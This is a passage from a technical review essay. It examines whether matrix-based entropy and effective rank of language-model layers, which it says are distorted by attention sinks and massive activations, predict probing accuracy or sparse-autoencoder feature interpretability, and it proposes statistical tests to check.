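The paper and its appendices don't report perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) or probing accuracy for the ablated models, so it is unclear whether these models still work. This is a serious omission, because if the ablation broke the model, that alone might explain the high entropy. The experiment shows that the drop depends on the massive activation, but it doesn't show whether the model benefits from the drop or the activation.

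Sun and colleagues' work helps with the second question. They trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time, and measured perplexity (lower is better), sinks and the largest activation.

| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Additional normalisation of each update | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
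| DynamicTanh, which limits each coordinate separately, in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Learned gate on each channel of the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

A model can therefore predict text about equally well without massive activations, as long as it trains without them from the start. Sinks and massive activations can also occur separately. The DynamicTanh model has many sinks but no very large activations, while the model trained only on later positions has enormous activations and few sinks.

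*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* calls attention sinks and the drop in entropy "two sides of the same coin" because it traces both to massive activations. Sinks that form without massive activations weaken that claim, but they don't contradict the ablation results. The sinks in Llama 3 8B developed together with its massive activations and may depend on them, whereas a model that never had massive activations can learn another way to produce sinks. The paper also mentions exceptions in which sinks remained after the ablation restored the entropy.

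Sun and colleagues did not measure entropy. The theorem implies that their models with small activations would not have a drop caused by one long token, unless one token is still much longer than the rest, which an activation of 520 could cause. Computing the entropy curve for these models would be a good test, because they work properly and the ablated models may not.

Weakening the effect in an existing model also seems to do little harm. Shi and colleagues masked the coordinates entering the attention step that had the largest learned weights in the preceding normalisation. Without further training, this raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points on five benchmarks. The masking changes the input to attention rather than the residual stream itself, so it is weaker evidence about the entropy drop.

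### How the earlier evidence fits

Most of Skean and colleagues' observations would also be expected if massive activations cause the drop. Massive activations accumulate in the residual stream, where entropy falls sharply. They have less effect on the normalised inputs to attention and the MLP, where entropy falls only mildly.

BERT's repeated normalisation prevents very large values from building up. Its first token can also attend to the whole text, so that token doesn't go through the fixed transformation that makes the first token of an autoregressive model predictable. Autoregressive models may therefore be prone to the drop because of how they restrict attention rather than because next-token prediction requires them to discard information, but no experiment has separated these possibilities.

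The repetition experiment is harder to explain. If the BOS token dominates as it does in the worked example, replacing 50 of the 99 other tokens with copies of one vector lowers the effective rank only from 1.11 to 1.08, but Skean and colleagues saw a sharp fall in the middle layers. Either the first token was less dominant in their prompts, or repetition also changed the lengths of the other tokens' vectors. Reporting the vector lengths would settle the question.

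### What happens to the other tokens

The other tokens may still lose some information, but the usual score can't show whether they do. The simplest way to measure how much they compress would be to run the model normally and leave the BOS row out of the matrix, but *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* does not report the resulting curve.

The ablation gives values of 0.4 to 0.5. If these are normalised entropies, as the plots indicate, a 200-token prompt has about 8 to 14 effective directions. That is far below 200, so the ordinary tokens do share many directions, but the middle layers no longer stand out. If the values are in bits, as the text says, the prompt has only about 1.3 to 1.4 effective directions, and considerable compression remains. The ablation also changes how attention works in later layers, so deleting the row instead might give a different result.

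Normalising every token avoids that problem because it doesn't change the model. In Wang's measurements of Qwen3-0.6B, normalising raised the middle layer's effective rank above the last layer's, so the middle layer's tokens still point in many directions.

Llama and similar models also normalise each token's vector before every attention step and MLP, so the length of the BOS vector doesn't make the other tokens harder to read. It does affect them indirectly, because the BOS token attracts attention that might otherwise go to them.

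Researchers still often interpret the low score as a loss of capacity. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2 billion parameters and found that its normalised entropy fell almost to zero in the middle layers, which they interpreted as the token representations collapsing into very few directions. They then trained a model of the same size whose middle layers narrow to 30 percent of the standard width three quarters of the way through the network. It avoided the collapse and had a slightly lower loss, 2.726 compared with 2.751.

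Wu and colleagues' analysis doesn't separate the first token from the others, so the near-zero entropy could come from a single long vector. The narrower model might then have higher entropy because its massive activations are smaller, not because its other tokens are more varied. The analysis also includes coordinates that the narrow layers can neither read nor change. These coordinates carry over values from earlier layers, which can make the hidden states more varied without any contribution from the middle layers. Recomputing both curves with normalised tokens and only the active coordinates would address both concerns.

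### Mixing, compressing and refining

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* uses massive activations to divide a model's depth into three phases, which it calls Mix-Compress-Refine.

In the first phase, up to about 20 percent of the depth, tokens attend broadly to one another and gather context. The researchers measure this with a mixing score, the entropy of each token's attention weights averaged over heads, which is high when tokens attend evenly to many others. (This entropy is unrelated to that of the hidden states.) The score starts at about 0.7 to 0.75 and drops to between 0.3 and 0.4 after the first few layers.

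The second phase, which lasts until about 85 percent of the model's depth, begins when massive activations appear. Prompt entropy falls, and attention sinks limit how much information moves between tokens. The researchers suggest that this keeps repeated mixing from making the tokens too similar. The strength of the sinks depends on the prompt, while the amount of mixing in the early layers varies little between prompts.

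In the last phase, the token vectors become more equal in length and entropy recovers. Many heads now attend to the current token or the previous one, which the researchers interpret as refining each token's prediction. They also use the phases to explain why different tasks work best at different depths.

The recovery involves two processes. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* finds that the vectors of ordinary tokens start growing at around 40 to 60 percent of the depth, while the BOS token's vector usually stays long. Sun and colleagues find that the massive activations disappear abruptly near the end of the model, which in Llama 3 8B means the last layer. The two processes could explain why entropy recovers gradually over many layers and can still jump at the end. The worked example shows that growth in the ordinary tokens' vectors can raise the score even if no token changes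 direction.

The boundaries between the phases are approximate, and in some models the mixing phase lasts for a single layer. Bloom 1.7B, the only one of the six main models without rotary position encoding (a common way of representing word order), returns to broad mixing in its last layers. The researchers note that their account covers only decoder-only transformers, and that models with other attention patterns or without a BOS token may behave differently. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that the phases are not required for good language modelling, since models without massive activations or strong sinks reach similar perplexity.

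The name of the second phase is the weakest part of the account, because the dominant direction in the middle layers can't carry the context of a particular text. According to the paper, a few dominant directions there preserve the high-level context and discard redundant information. But in its own measurements, the dominant direction is almost entirely that of the BOS token, whose hidden state in an autoregressive model is the same for every prompt. If the middle layers do summarise the text, the summary must be in the other tokens, which hardly affect the score at that depth.

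## Does the score predict probing accuracy?

A score that mostly reflects the length of one token vector could still be useful if it identified the layers that work best. There is good evidence that middle layers often work better than the last layer. The evidence that a layer's entropy or effective rank predicts how well that layer works is much weaker, because most of it comes from comparing two curves that both change with depth.

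### Middle layers often beat the last one

In 2024, Skean and colleagues tested every layer of three models on tasks from the MTEB benchmark and compared the last layer with the best one.

| Model | Tasks where the last layer is not the best | Last layer, average | Best layer, average | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec 8B | 100% | 64.7% | 66.8% | 2.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 96.6% | 49.8% | 53.3% | 3.5 |
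| Mamba-130M | 100% | 46.9% | 50.9% | 4.0 |

The percentages of tasks in which another layer beats the last one are weaker evidence than they appear. If all 24 layers of Pythia-410M were equally good and only noise determined the best one, another layer would still beat the last in 23 of 24 tasks on average, or 95.8 percent. (The reported 96.6 percent matches 28 of 29 tasks, so it may not cover all 32.) The reported gains are also somewhat too high if the researchers chose the best layer using the same test scores they report, because the highest of 24 noisy scores usually overstates that layer's true performance.

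The finding is more convincing because *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* later replicated it on 32 MTEB tasks, using five models with up to 8 billion parameters. Performance peaked between 25 and 75 percent of the depth and was 10 to 20 percent better there than in early or late layers, which is too large a difference for noise to explain. Linear probes trained on every layer also did best in the middle layers, using four sets of multiple-choice questions and SST-2, a collection of sentences with positive or negative sentiment.

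Brain-imaging research also supports an advantage for intermediate layers, according to López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, who reviewed 25 studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025). Most of these studies fit a linear map from a model's hidden states to recorded brain activity, which is a kind of probe.

### The best layer depends on the task

Later layers do better than middle layers on some tasks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* also used the logit lens, which applies a model's own output step to the hidden states of an earlier layer. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from more than 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the last one. On multiple-choice questions answered with the same method, accuracy in the larger models stayed almost flat until 40 to 60 percent of the depth and then rose sharply.

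For ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, a linear probe therefore works best on the middle layers, while the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to a layer, works best near the end. Early layers might do badly with the logit lens only because they represent words in different coordinates from the last layer. To check, the researchers repeated the test with the tuned lens, which first trains a small correction for each layer, and found no meaningful difference in how accuracy changed with depth.

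The best layer for probing also depends on what the probe tests for. Cheng and colleagues probed six language models for various properties of sentences. Probes for meaning did best near the layers where intrinsic dimension peaks, whereas probes for surface properties of the text did worse with depth.

A label-free score gives a layer the same value for every task, so any claim that it predicts the layer's usefulness must be about a particular group of tasks.

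### What the correlations show

In their 2025 paper, Skean and colleagues compared several scores with MTEB performance in Pythia-410M. Besides entropy and LiDAR, they used three scores that don't measure the evenness of a spectrum:

- Curvature, as described earlier, measures how sharply the path from token to token turns.
- InfoNCE measures how hard it is to match two altered copies of a prompt among the copies of many other prompts. A lower loss means that the alterations matter less.
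- DiME uses matrix-based entropy to compare true pairs of altered copies with random pairs. A higher value means that true pairs are more alike than random ones.

All of these scores were strongly related to performance, most strongly DiME, curvature and InfoNCE. The main text reports the strength of each relationship as a distance correlation, which ranges from 0 to 1 and detects curved relationships as well as straight ones. It has no sign, so it can't show whether high or low entropy is better. It also tends to be too high in small samples, and two unrelated sets of 24 values typically have a distance correlation of about 0.3.

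The sign of each relationship appears only in an appendix, which also reports two rank correlations. It is negative for every score except InfoNCE, so layers with lower entropy did better. This fits the idea that compression helps but conflicts with the paper's theoretical argument that higher entropy often makes a representation more robust.

The signs for the other scores are also puzzling. High DiME and LiDAR values and a low InfoNCE loss all mean that a layer represents altered copies of a prompt consistently. If the appendix plots the InfoNCE loss, all three signs mean that the better layers are *less* robust to typing errors. If it instead plots the amount of information estimated from the loss, the sign for InfoNCE contradicts the other two. The caption also describes task performance as "averaged across layers", so it is unclear whether each data point is a layer.

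The ranking was different for BERT, where dataset entropy and LiDAR were most strongly related to performance. Someone with a new model and no labels would therefore not know which score to trust.

Skean and colleagues also report that, for Llama 3 8B, intermediate-layer entropy has a correlation of −0.43 with accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each data point is a subject, and accuracy comes from the model's final output, so the correlation means that the model tends to do better on subjects whose prompts have lower entropy. It doesn't show which layer to choose. Entropy accounts for about 18 percent of the variance in accuracy across subjects. If the subjects count as independent observations, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.62 to −0.19.

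Prompt length could explain at least some of this. When a BOS token dominates a layer, longer prompts have higher entropy, as the previous section's worked example showed. If subjects with long questions are also harder, entropy and accuracy will be negatively correlated even if compression has no effect on accuracy. Comparing subjects with similar prompt lengths would test this.

Mamba2-8B showed no such relationship, but its accuracy was 26.8 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers. On a subject with 100 questions, luck alone typically moves a score by about 4 points. There was therefore little real variation in accuracy across subjects for entropy to predict.

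Middle layers can outperform the last layer without a compression valley. Skean and colleagues report that intermediate layers beat the last layer in every architecture they tested, including BERT, whose entropy stays high throughout. Mamba-130M had the largest gain in the MTEB table, yet the entropy curve of the related Mamba-370M is nearly flat.

The valley also covers too much of a typical model to identify the best layer. It runs from about 20 to 85 percent of the model's depth, so a layer picked at random has about a 65 percent chance of being inside it. In Llama 3 8B, entropy is low almost from the first layer, although early layers generally do worse on MTEB than middle ones.

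### Where higher scores are better

Garrido and colleagues originally found the opposite when they tested RankMe on image models, where a higher score generally meant better performance. LiDAR should predict performance even better, because it discounts directions that only reflect irrelevant changes to an input. In Pythia-410M, however, higher LiDAR scores also tended to accompany worse performance.

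A later study of audio models supports the claim that higher is better. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unify Variables in Neural Scaling Laws for General Audio Representations*, computed RankMe for many versions of an audio model and compared it with performance on 16 tasks from a benchmark called HEAR. They fitted the curve

Q = Q∞ − (C/R)^k

where Q is the average benchmark score, R is RankMe, and Q∞, C and k are constants estimated from the data. Performance rises with RankMe and levels off at Q∞.

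The models ranged from 27 million to 707 million parameters, and their embeddings from 128 to 1,536 numbers. Small models score low partly because RankMe can't exceed the length of the embedding, and they probably also perform worse. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Deng and colleagues varied only the share of audio hidden during training, between 30 and 95 percent. RankMe and performance still rose together. The classifier was a small neural network rather than a linear probe, and the study compared models rather than layers.

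Deng and colleagues justify using RankMe by citing Cover's theorem, which they take to mean that linear classifiers work better when the features have higher rank. The theorem gives the number of ways to label a set of points that a linear classifier can reproduce. For points in general position, this number depends on how many points and dimensions there are, not on how evenly the points are spread. The theorem therefore supports a link with ordinary rank, but not with effective rank.

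Cheng and colleagues did compare layers, and also found that those with higher intrinsic dimension predicted brain activity better. They used recordings from people listening to stories. In Pythia-410M, the rank correlation between a layer's intrinsic dimension and how well it predicted brain activity was 0.91 for brain scans (fMRI) and 0.88 for electrodes placed on the brain (ECoG). Across all the language and speech models, the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension was usually at most one layer away from the best predictor. The largest gap was 5 layers, in a model with 40.

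| Study | What is compared | Score | Relationship with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues, 2025 | Pythia-410M on MTEB, apparently by layer | Entropy and most other scores | Negative |
| Skean and colleagues, 2025 | BERT on MTEB, apparently by layer | Dataset entropy and LiDAR | Strong, sign not stated |
| Skean and colleagues, 2024 | MMLU subjects in Llama 3 8B | Prompt entropy | −0.43 |
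| Cheng and colleagues | Layers of Pythia-410M, brain activity | Intrinsic dimension | 0.91 and 0.88 |
| Garrido and colleagues | Image models trained with one method | RankMe | Generally positive |
| Deng and colleagues | Audio models | RankMe | Positive, levelling off |

The positive results all come from comparing different images, audio clips or passages, so the relationship may not be positive for prompt entropy, which compares the tokens of one prompt.

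### Why curves across depth correlate so easily

Entropy and probing accuracy can correlate strongly across layers even if nothing connects them except that both change with depth. Suppose a model's probing accuracy peaks halfway through its layers, while its entropy reaches a minimum at 60 percent of the depth. If both curves are parabolas, their correlation is about −0.79. If the peak and the minimum were at the same depth, it would be −1. Any other quantity with a single bump or dip near the middle would correlate with accuracy about as strongly.

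Neighbouring layers also have similar values, because each layer only adds an update to the residual stream. Twenty-four layers therefore provide much less evidence than 24 independent observations. A standard approximation for the effective number of observations is

n(1 − r₁r₂) / (1 + r₁r₂)

where n is the number of layers, and r₁ and r₂ measure how strongly each curve's values correlate with those of the next layer. If both are 0.8, then 24 layers are worth about 5 observations. With so few, even a correlation of 0.85 would not be significant at the usual 5 percent level. BERT-base has only 12 layers to begin with.

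Adding more tasks doesn't solve this problem. With 32 tasks and 24 layers, a plot could have 768 points, but if the researchers compute entropy once per layer on a standard set of texts, those points still have only 24 different entropy values.

A common remedy is to correlate the changes from one layer to the next instead of the values. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* does this when comparing entropy with the length of the BOS vector. Using changes removes a steady upward or downward trend, but not a shared bump. The changes along a parabola form a straight line, so the changes along two opposite parabolas still have a correlation of −1. To remove the bump, a researcher has to fit a curve over depth to each quantity and compare the residuals.

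Cheng and colleagues did more than most to rule out alternative explanations, including each layer's next-token prediction error as a competing predictor. For fMRI, intrinsic dimension still predicted how well a layer matched brain activity, while prediction error added nothing. For ECoG, both mattered, but intrinsic dimension had almost four times the effect. Prediction error falls steadily from the first layer to the last, so including it partly controls for depth, but it can't account for a peak in the middle layers.

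They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training. The peak in intrinsic dimension moved between layers before settling at or next to the layers that best predicted brain activity, which would be unlikely if the peak only reflected a layer's position. Across layers and training checkpoints, intrinsic dimension and fMRI prediction accuracy had a correlation of 0.96, but this is harder to interpret because both generally grow during training and would correlate for that reason alone.

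Their last control tested whether high dimension alone is enough to predict brain activity. They assigned random vectors to words and transformed these vectors into random features with an intrinsic dimension above 150. The features had a correlation of about 0.04 with brain activity, while trained models' layers with lower intrinsic dimension reached more than 0.1. They concluded that high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features of language, not what makes a layer predict brain activity well.

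### What a linear probe can undo

There is also a mathematical reason why the score need not predict probing accuracy. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Applying an invertible linear map to all the hidden states doesn't change which predictions a probe can make, because a new set of weights can cancel the map exactly. But the map can change the score from almost its minimum to its maximum.

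For example, suppose each hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 10 or −10 and is unrelated to the label, while the second is 0.1 for positive reviews and −0.1 for negative ones. If the four combinations are equally common, the eigenvalue effective rank is 1.001. A probe with a weight of 0 on the first coordinate and 10 on the second classifies every review correctly. Multiplying the second coordinate by 100 raises the effective rank to 2, the highest possible value, but a probe with a weight of 0.1 on that coordinate is still 100 percent accurate.

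The same is true in general. If z is a hidden state, w the probe's weights and A an invertible matrix, the map turns z into Az. The new weights (Aᵀ)⁻¹w give the same result as before, because

((Aᵀ)⁻¹w)ᵀ(Az) = wᵀA⁻¹Az = wᵀz.

If a matrix has full column rank, a linear map called whitening can make all the eigenvalues equal. Whitening also works for dataset entropy, because averaging the tokens and then applying the map gives the same vector as applying the map to each token and then averaging.

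With prompt entropy, one map usually can't maximise the score for every prompt at once, but it can still change the score a lot. In the previous section's worked example, shrinking the BOS token's direction by a factor of 100 raises the effective rank from 1.11 to 100. A linear probe on any of the prompt's tokens, or on their average, could still do exactly as well.

This argument assumes that the probe can use any weights, but researchers often penalise large weights to prevent overfitting. Ridge regression, a common way to do this, multiplies the probe's unpenalised fit along each direction by λ/(λ + c), where λ is the direction's eigenvalue and c is the strength of the penalty. The probe therefore relies less on directions with small eigenvalues. With a penalty of 1, the eigenvalues 16, 4, 1 and 1 from the earlier four-token example give factors of 0.94, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.50.

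Stopping the training early has a similar effect, because a probe learns to use strong directions first. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* trained its probes without a penalty, but for only one pass through the data and with the same learning rate at every layer. Hidden states also usually have larger norms in deeper layers, so some of the differences between layers could come from how quickly the probes learned rather than from what the hidden states contained. Training until accuracy stops improving, with a learning rate tuned for each layer, would rule this out.

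When a penalty or short training limits the probe, the spectrum does affect accuracy, but whether high or low entropy is better depends on the label. An uneven spectrum helps if the label depends on the strongest directions, because the probe ignores the noise in the weak ones, but it hurts if the label depends on a weak direction, as in the review example. Finding out which case applies requires labels, which the score was supposed to make unnecessary.

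Another objection is that many embedding tasks don't use a trained probe. Of the 32 MTEB tasks, 10 are classification tasks, for which MTEB trains a small classifier. The other 22 involve grouping, ranking or matching texts and depend on the distances or angles between vectors, so an invertible map can change their results. For instance, if the strongest direction mostly reflects text length, shrinking that direction could stop the model from grouping texts by length. The score might then be related to performance on these tasks, but whether a higher score meant better or worse performance would again depend on what the strongest direction represents. Reporting correlations separately for the 10 classification tasks and the 22 others would show whether this matters.

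Training may produce only certain kinds of spectra, and the score may predict accuracy among those. The argument about linear maps doesn't rule this out, but it shows that the relationship can't be derived from the formula, so researchers need to test it in each type of model.

### The proof that links InfoNCE to entropy

Skean and colleagues do offer a theoretical reason to expect a relationship. Their Theorem 3 states that

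log N − InfoNCE ≤ I(X; Z) ≤ H(Z)

where N is the number of samples, X is the input, Z is its representation, and I(X; Z) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one tells us about the other. They interpret H(Z) as dataset entropy and conclude that reducing the InfoNCE loss means learning a representation with higher entropy.

The inequality is correct for Shannon entropy, which depends only on how likely each representation is. The proof does not cover matrix-based entropy, which depends on where the representations are in space. The appendix describes H(Z) as "analogous" to dataset entropy.

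The inequality can fail when we replace one entropy with the other. Suppose a layer spaces 100 prompts evenly around a circle and gives both altered copies of each prompt the same position. The cloud has two equal eigenvalues, so its dataset entropy is log 2, or 0.69. InfoNCE's temperature setting controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss for these prompts is 2.55. The left side of the inequality is then 4.61 − 2.55 = 2.06, about three times the dataset entropy that is supposed to limit it. As the temperature falls, the loss approaches zero and the gap widens.

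Shannon entropy is also of little use for judging which layer is better. If a model gives distinct prompts distinct vectors at every layer, H(Z) is the same at every layer, because it depends only on how often each prompt occurs. The upper bound in the theorem then doesn't change with depth, while the matrix-based entropy can change greatly.

### A test that separates the score from depth

A convincing test would need many models from several families, with the entropy and probing accuracy of every layer. A simple first step is to correlate each model's entropy curve with its own accuracy curve and with those of the other models, after matching layers by relative depth. Ten models give 10 correct pairs and 90 mismatched ones. If the mismatched pairs correlate almost as strongly as the correct ones, the relationship comes from a general curve shape that the models share, and a model's own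 entropy adds little.

The next step is to compare two regressions that predict a layer's probing accuracy. The first uses only the layer's relative depth and its square, which allows accuracy to peak in the middle layers. The second adds the entropy score. The researcher fits both to all but one family of models, then predicts the accuracy of each layer in the family left out. The score is informative if adding it improves these predictions. The test leaves out whole families because two sizes of Pythia are too similar to count as independent evidence.

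Comparing the same layer across different training runs of one architecture would hold depth fixed. If runs with lower entropy at layer 12 also have more accurate probes there, depth can't be the reason. The runs should differ only in their random initialization and be compared at the same point in training, since entropy and accuracy both change as a model learns.

Researchers could also compute the score with and without the BOS token's row, and with and without normalising the tokens, while always training the probe on the same hidden states. If the correlation with accuracy disappears when the BOS row is removed, the score was measuring the length of that token's vector. Disabling the massive activation itself is a less clean test because it also changes the other tokens.

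Untrained models provide a useful baseline. López-Cardona and colleagues review a study that compared trained language models with untrained ones of the same architecture and vector length. Larger models had seemed to predict brain activity better, but this advantage shrank or reversed once the researchers accounted for vector length. A similar comparison would show how much of a layer's probing accuracy comes from training and how much from having many coordinates.

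Finally, the tasks used to choose the best layer should differ from those used to measure its advantage. Otherwise, a layer that did well by chance will look better than it is, and a score could seem useful when it has only predicted noise.

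## Does the score track how interpretable the features are?

No published study seems to compare a layer's matrix-based entropy or effective rank with ratings of how interpretable its features are. Researchers have measured the two separately, sometimes in the same model, and the closest comparisons show little sign of a general relationship. Such a relationship is also doubtful on mathematical grounds, because the score doesn't depend on which directions concepts occupy or how many concepts share a direction.

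### What would count as evidence

A direct test would measure interpretability at many layers of a model and compute the score for the same layers. One way to measure interpretability is to have people judge individual features. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two raters inspected 30 random features from each sparse autoencoder. They looked at the 20 passages that activated each feature most strongly, and at the feature's effect on the model's output, then decided whether it had a clear explanation. Rating features by hand is slow, and a sample of 30 gives only a rough estimate. If about 80 percent of features are interpretable, two layers have to differ by about 20 percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

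Language models can rate many more features. For *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o read the 20 strongest passages for each feature, described the pattern and rated its clarity from 1 to 5. When the researchers checked some features by hand, they agreed that about 10 percent were not interpretable. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a similar procedure with 100 features per training method and also compares GPT-4o's ratings with those of human annotators.

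Another approach tests whether an explanation of a feature can predict its activations. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo wrote an explanation from five of the passages that most strongly activated a feature, and GPT-3.5 Turbo used it to predict the feature's activations on a sample of strongly activating passages. These tests mostly use passages that strongly activate the feature, so a feature can get a good rating even if its weaker activations follow no pattern.

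Sparse probing trains a classifier on only a few features at a time. If the classifier detects a concept accurately, those features match the concept closely. Tests of concept separation check whether a method can isolate one attribute, such as a city's country, from others, such as its language. Both kinds of test need careful interpretation. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe can do well by memorising individual words, and that a model doesn't necessarily use a concept that a probe can detect.

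### Which layers have the clearest features?

Studies that rate features by layer disagree about which layers have the most interpretable ones. *CE-Bench* (2025) compares layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 and gives the highest interpretability scores to layers 10 and 15. In *FADE* (2025), which measures how well descriptions match features in Gemma-2-2b, layer 12 is the hardest to interpret and layer 20 does best on most measures. The researchers inspected 50 random features by hand and confirmed the result for layer 12.

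*SAEExplainer* (2026) tests five layers of the larger Gemma-2-9B. All three of its measures peak at 30 percent of the depth and dip at 50 percent. Towards the final layer, explanations still accurately predict which inputs activate a feature but get steadily worse at predicting its effect on the output.

The result can also depend on how researchers score explanations. In *From Input to Output* (2026), explanations predict a feature's activations best at layer 0, where features often respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. The score for explaining a feature's function is highest at layer 24, at 4.28, compared with 3.94 at layers 0 and 18. Some of the difference between layers comes from the explanation method. Refining the explanations raised the score for output effects from 0.23 at layer 0 and 0.47 at layer 24 to close to 0.7 at both.

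These patterns don't match the compression valley well. If Gemma 2 models have low entropy from about 20 to 85 percent of their depth, as other models do, the valley contains both the best and worst layers in *FADE* and both the peak and the dip in *SAEExplainer*. Even if the valley matched one of these curves perfectly, we still wouldn't know which curve measures interpretability correctly.

The ratings also depend on how researchers train the sparse autoencoder. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* compares autoencoders trained to reconstruct a layer's hidden states with others trained to preserve the model's output and later layers. When the researchers compared autoencoders that harmed the model's predictions equally, the second type had more interpretable features at layers 2 and 6, but there was no significant difference at layer 10.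 When they compared autoencoders with the same number of active features, there was no significant difference at any layer. Both types used the same hidden states, so a score computed from those states can't explain the difference.

### The spectrum of the features themselves

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) computed spectra layer by layer, using the public Gemma Scope sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b. It computed them from the feature directions in each autoencoder's dictionary rather than from hidden states, so a feature that activates once in a million tokens counts as much as one that activates in every sentence.

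They fitted a power law to the 100 largest eigenvalues at each layer. The slope was steepest in the middle, at −0.47 for layer 12, compared with −0.24 for layer 0 and −0.25 for layer 24. They suggest that the middle layers may be a bottleneck that compresses information into fewer directions.

The compression is modest in terms of effective rank. If the 100 eigenvalues followed these power laws exactly, the eigenvalue effective rank would be about 86 at layer 12 and 97 at the other two layers. Li and colleagues also found that the eigenvalues of the hidden states declined much more slowly than those of the features, so the dictionary's spectrum isn't a substitute for the layer's.

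The paper also reports a "clustering entropy", which is how far the cloud's estimated entropy falls below that of a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance. A higher value should mean stronger clustering, but the paper describes the middle layers as both strongly clustered and low in clustering entropy, so the direction of this result is unclear. The printed formula for the Gaussian's entropy is also missing a factor of one half in front of the sum of the log-eigenvalues.

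Li and colleagues report no interpretability ratings, but they did test how well concepts separate. They took the differences between the vectors of related words, such as a country and its capital, and used linear discriminant analysis to group them by relation. The groups were easier to separate at layer 12 than in early layers. *FADE* reports that the features at the same layer of the same model are the hardest to describe. Either result alone could suggest a link between the steep spectrum and interpretability, but the two links would run in opposite directions.

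### Effective rank and dead features

The closest thing to a direct test concerns "dead" features, which never activate. Sparse autoencoders often end up with many of them, which wastes space in the dictionary. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares the number of dead features with effective rank across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using the sparse autoencoders from *Llama Scope*. (This is not the Wang who measured Qwen3-0.6B.) The paper computes effective rank with the RankMe formula on 10 million centred token vectors, excluding those with extremely large norms.

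Activations with lower effective rank had more dead features. The attention outputs had effective ranks of about 60 percent of the full width and many dead features at every layer. The residual stream and most MLP outputs had effective ranks of about 90 percent and far fewer dead features.

The researchers then trained their own autoencoders with different settings. The table shows the results for dictionaries of 32,768 features. The maximum rank is 4,096.

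| Vectors | Effective rank | Dead features, 32 active per token | Dead features, 128 active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 7 | 2,351 | 90.3% | 57.0% |
| Attention output, layer 15 | 2,506 | 79.9% | 25.6% |
| Attention output, layer 23 | 2,654 | 70.5% | 39.0% |
| Residual stream, layer 7 | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | 3,611 | 45.7% | 0.1% |
| Residual stream, layer 23 | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

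Attention outputs and the residual stream differ clearly, but effective rank is much less informative about layers of the same type. The three residual layers have nearly identical ranks, yet their shares of dead features range from 0.3 to 45.7 percent when 32 features are active per token. With 128 active features, the attention output at layer 15 has fewer dead features than the one at layer 23, even though its rank is lower.

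Wang and colleagues also found a way to avoid most dead features without changing the hidden states. They started each feature in the space spanned by the 768 strongest directions instead of pointing it in a random direction. For the attention output at layer 15, this reduced the average number of dead features from 16,144 to 4. An existing method that adds a penalty for inactive features reduced the average to 55. The effective rank was the same in all three cases, so even if low rank makes dead features more likely, most of them can be avoided. Wang and colleagues call low rank a key factor in their abstract, but they say in their discussion that the causal mechanism is unresolved.

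*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers a different explanation. If all the hidden states share a large offset, features that point away from it are inactive from the start and receive no training signal, while features that point towards it tend to be always active. Wang and colleagues' score doesn't reflect such an offset, because they subtracted the average before computing it. An offset might explain why layer 15 of the residual stream has so many more dead features than its neighbours, but neither paper tests this.

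A dead feature is different from an uninterpretable one. Raters usually leave dead features out, as they did for *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, so a dictionary could have 90 percent dead features and still get a perfect rating for the rest.

*Llama Scope*'s ratings and Wang and colleagues' ranks come close to a direct test. The ratings cover layers 7, 15 and 23 of the residual stream, and the table above gives the ranks for the same layers. But there are only three layers, and their ranks differ by at most 1.5 percent, so any difference in the ratings would be weak evidence about how effective rank relates to interpretability.

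### Why a low score might mean clearer concepts

The score and interpretability may be linked through superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. When directions overlap, activating one concept partly activates others. If the middle layers discard details and keep only a few concepts, the directions of those concepts might barely overlap. Those layers would then have low scores and interpretable features.

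Whether a lower score means more interpretable features depends on whether the number of concepts falls along with the number of directions. If a layer represents the same number of concepts in fewer directions, the concepts have to overlap more, and interpretability should get worse. The score alone can't distinguish these two cases.

A dominant direction also doesn't have to represent a useful concept. In layer 0 of Gemma-2-2b, Li and colleagues found that the strongest direction among differences between related words mainly reflected word length. This direction hid the similarity between word pairs such as Austria–Vienna and Switzerland–Bern, which became much clearer after they projected out such directions.

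### Four concepts that always score 4

A small example shows what the score leaves out. Suppose a layer has four neurons and represents four equally common concepts as (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Each neuron responds to exactly one concept, so the layer is easy to interpret. The four eigenvalues are equal, so the effective rank is 4.

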